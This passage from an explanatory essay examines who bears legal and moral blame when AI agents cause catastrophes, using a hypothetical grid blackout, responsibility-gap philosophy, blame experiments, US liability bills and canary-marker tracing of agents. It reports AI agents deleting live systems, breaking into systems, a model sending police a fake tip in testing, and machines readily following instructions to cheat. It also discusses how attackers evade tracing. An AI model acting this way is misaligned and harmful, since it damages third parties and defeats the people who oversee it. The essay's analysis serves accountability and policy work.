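Commanders can already be hard to hold responsible for what distant human troops do. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes his men had committed in the Central African Republic, finding that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander. An officer whose AI agent takes thousands of steps an hour could make the same argument about any one of those steps.

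Legislators could fix the first problem by covering conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, as California's SB 53 does for developers. They would still have to specify what a competent commander should check before the agent starts, because he may not have time to check afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think these problems are moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly blame people only for what they can control. A machine that learns as it operates may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming the machine would be pointless, and blaming the manufacturer or operator would be unjust if neither had enough control over it.

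Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the machine would make its own choices, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish an aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

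One reply is that the machine's choices are really human ones. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and that the word "autonomous" hides those decisions. This shows that people caused the harm, but not that any of them deserves blame, because each may have made a sensible choice with the information available.

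A better reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for releasing something they know they can't predict. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame even if he couldn't foresee whom it would bite. But this reply covers only risks that were unreasonable to take. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just war and robots' killings* (2016) that if a system is reliable enough to use, some of its failures may be nobody's fault, much as engineers may be blameless when a well-built structure fails.

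Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for a machine in advance. The firm's chief executive might sign a statement accepting responsibility for the trading agent before it starts. She would then have a strong reason to check it, and the victims would know whom to sue. But a person can agree to take blame she doesn't deserve, so her signature would justify making her pay damages more easily than it would justify sending her to prison.

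The gap in blame is therefore narrow. In version D, no one is to blame if the trader, the firm and the developer were all careful, and that wrongs nobody. It would be unjust to leave the families to pay, but strict liability or insurance can prevent this without finding anyone at fault.

### The nearest worker

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may have had very little control, but takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

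The danger is that blame falls on the person supervising a system and not on the company that designed it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed the system and given her the dull job of watching it.

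In the blackout case, the nearest worker might be a junior clerk on the night shift whose job is to approve the agent's actions. If he gets 400 requests an hour, he has nine seconds for each. His approval is recorded with his name and the time, but the decision to give him that many requests may be in the previous year's budget. Anyone assigning blame should ask what he could have noticed in nine seconds and who set his workload.

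Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in a self-driving car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough, according to the think tank interface. A law on AI agents could similarly shift liability from the user to the developer when the user has no time to read the requests they approve.

### How people assign blame

People who act through someone else often get less blame, and experiments suggest that acting through a machine can reduce blame even more. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied delegation between humans in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). One player could split money fairly among four people, split it unfairly, or let a second player decide. The people who lost out could pay to punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, they mostly punished him and largely spared the player who had delegated the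 choice.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. This is worrying because Köbis and colleagues found that machines also comply more readily than people with instructions to cheat. Someone who gives such an instruction to a machine may therefore be more likely to have it carried out and be punished less for it.

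The person at the controls may get more of the blame. For their 2020 paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars where a human and an automated system shared the driving. People blamed the human more when both made mistakes. When only one made a mistake, they blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine.

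These results suggest that the public might be too lenient with a trader who set a goal and went home, and too harsh on the clerk who clicked "approve". That is a guess, since none of the experiments included both roles. The delegation games also involved only small amounts of money, and people may look much harder for a culprit after 60 deaths and injuries.

### US law in December 2026

No federal statute specifies who is liable when an AI agent causes a catastrophe. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois don't settle this either. They centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

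The first signed version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to dividing responsibility. It counted harm by an "intervening human actor" against a developer only under certain conditions, including that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. That was a sensible test for version A because it depended on what the developer could have done about a malicious trader. The 2026 amendment removed the test when it replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

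The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to report such incidents at once and repair any harm.

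This policy depends on the lawsuits having a good chance of success. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and few precedents show how careful developers must be or how much responsibility users share. Companies won't know what to expect until one of them has lost a long case. That may be tolerable for a harm that happens often, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but for catastrophes it means the law would stay unclear until after the first one.

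Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make the law clearer. None of them was law at the start of December.

| Proposal | Who would pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Mainly developers, with separate rules for deployers | The system is defective, for example in its design or warnings |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (2026) | Developers and users | Reckless design or reckless deployment leads to hacking |
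| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan, 2026) | Developers | Their agents cause harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, 2026) | Developers | Their models take unintended actions against third parties |

Senator Josh Hawley's plan bases liability on fault. He told a Senate hearing that agents are "a product" and that the makers of a reckless one should be held responsible for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his bill would also state that AI companies, and people who use agents to commit crimes, can face criminal charges for hacking. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

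The SAFE AI Act draft may go furthest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call its liability rules ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The rules' reach depends largely on whose intentions decide whether an action was "unintended". If only the developer's intentions count, the developer could be liable for all four blackouts, since it wanted none of them. If the user's intentions also count, version A would fall outside the rules, because the trader intended the attack. Whether version B would too depends on the old dispute about whether a person intends a side effect that she knows will happen.

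The narrower reading has some merit, since a deliberate attack already has an obvious culprit. But the trader can't pay $700 million, and a developer that could have prevented the attack at little expense would owe nothing under the rule. A drafter could fix this by reviving New York's clause for deliberate attacks and keeping strict liability for the rest.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect. California or New York could act sooner, since the sponsors describe the draft as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

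### Tracing an agent to its owner

All these rules depend on someone knowing whose agent it was. The grid's engineers may see only that something has entered their control system from rented servers. The company that hosts the model can see which account is using it, but not what the agent is doing to the grid.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody had traced the agents to OpenAI until the two companies connected their investigations. Investigators can trace the agents in a single case, but the work is slow, and agents could produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

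Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker they call a canary in something the agent will read. The grid's engineers could add an invented reference code to a maintenance page just before the agent opens it. An authorised body, such as the police, would then ask the companies that host AI models to search a few minutes of their records for the code. If an account sent a model text containing the code, that account was running the agent. In tests where the operator did not try to hide, this worked almost perfectly.

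A malicious trader could filter out odd-looking codes before they reach the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the marker in the meaning of the text, for example in an unusual combination of subject and layout. The agent needs that information to do its job, so removing it would also make the agent worse at the attack.

The method has limits in a catastrophe. The agent must still be reading when somebody plants the marker, so the method won't help if the blackout took four minutes. It doesn't work on models that run entirely on the attacker's computers. It also identifies only an account, and the account holder may not be the person giving the orders. If thieves have taken over an engineer's computer and are giving orders through his account, the search will lead to the engineer.

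Several bills would make tracing easier. One by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the government's standards agency write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so those that don't want to be traced could ignore them. Srinivasan also proposes that agents log every handoff to another agent, because a record of only the last step may identify only the agent that carried out the command.

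Even after finding the account, investigators need the trader's command, the agent's warnings and her replies to determine which version of the blackout took place, so someone must have kept those records. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that would require companies to preserve forensic records, including the model itself, after certain incidents. If the law also covered the trader's conversation with the agent, investigators could use it to determine whether she committed murder or was merely unlucky.
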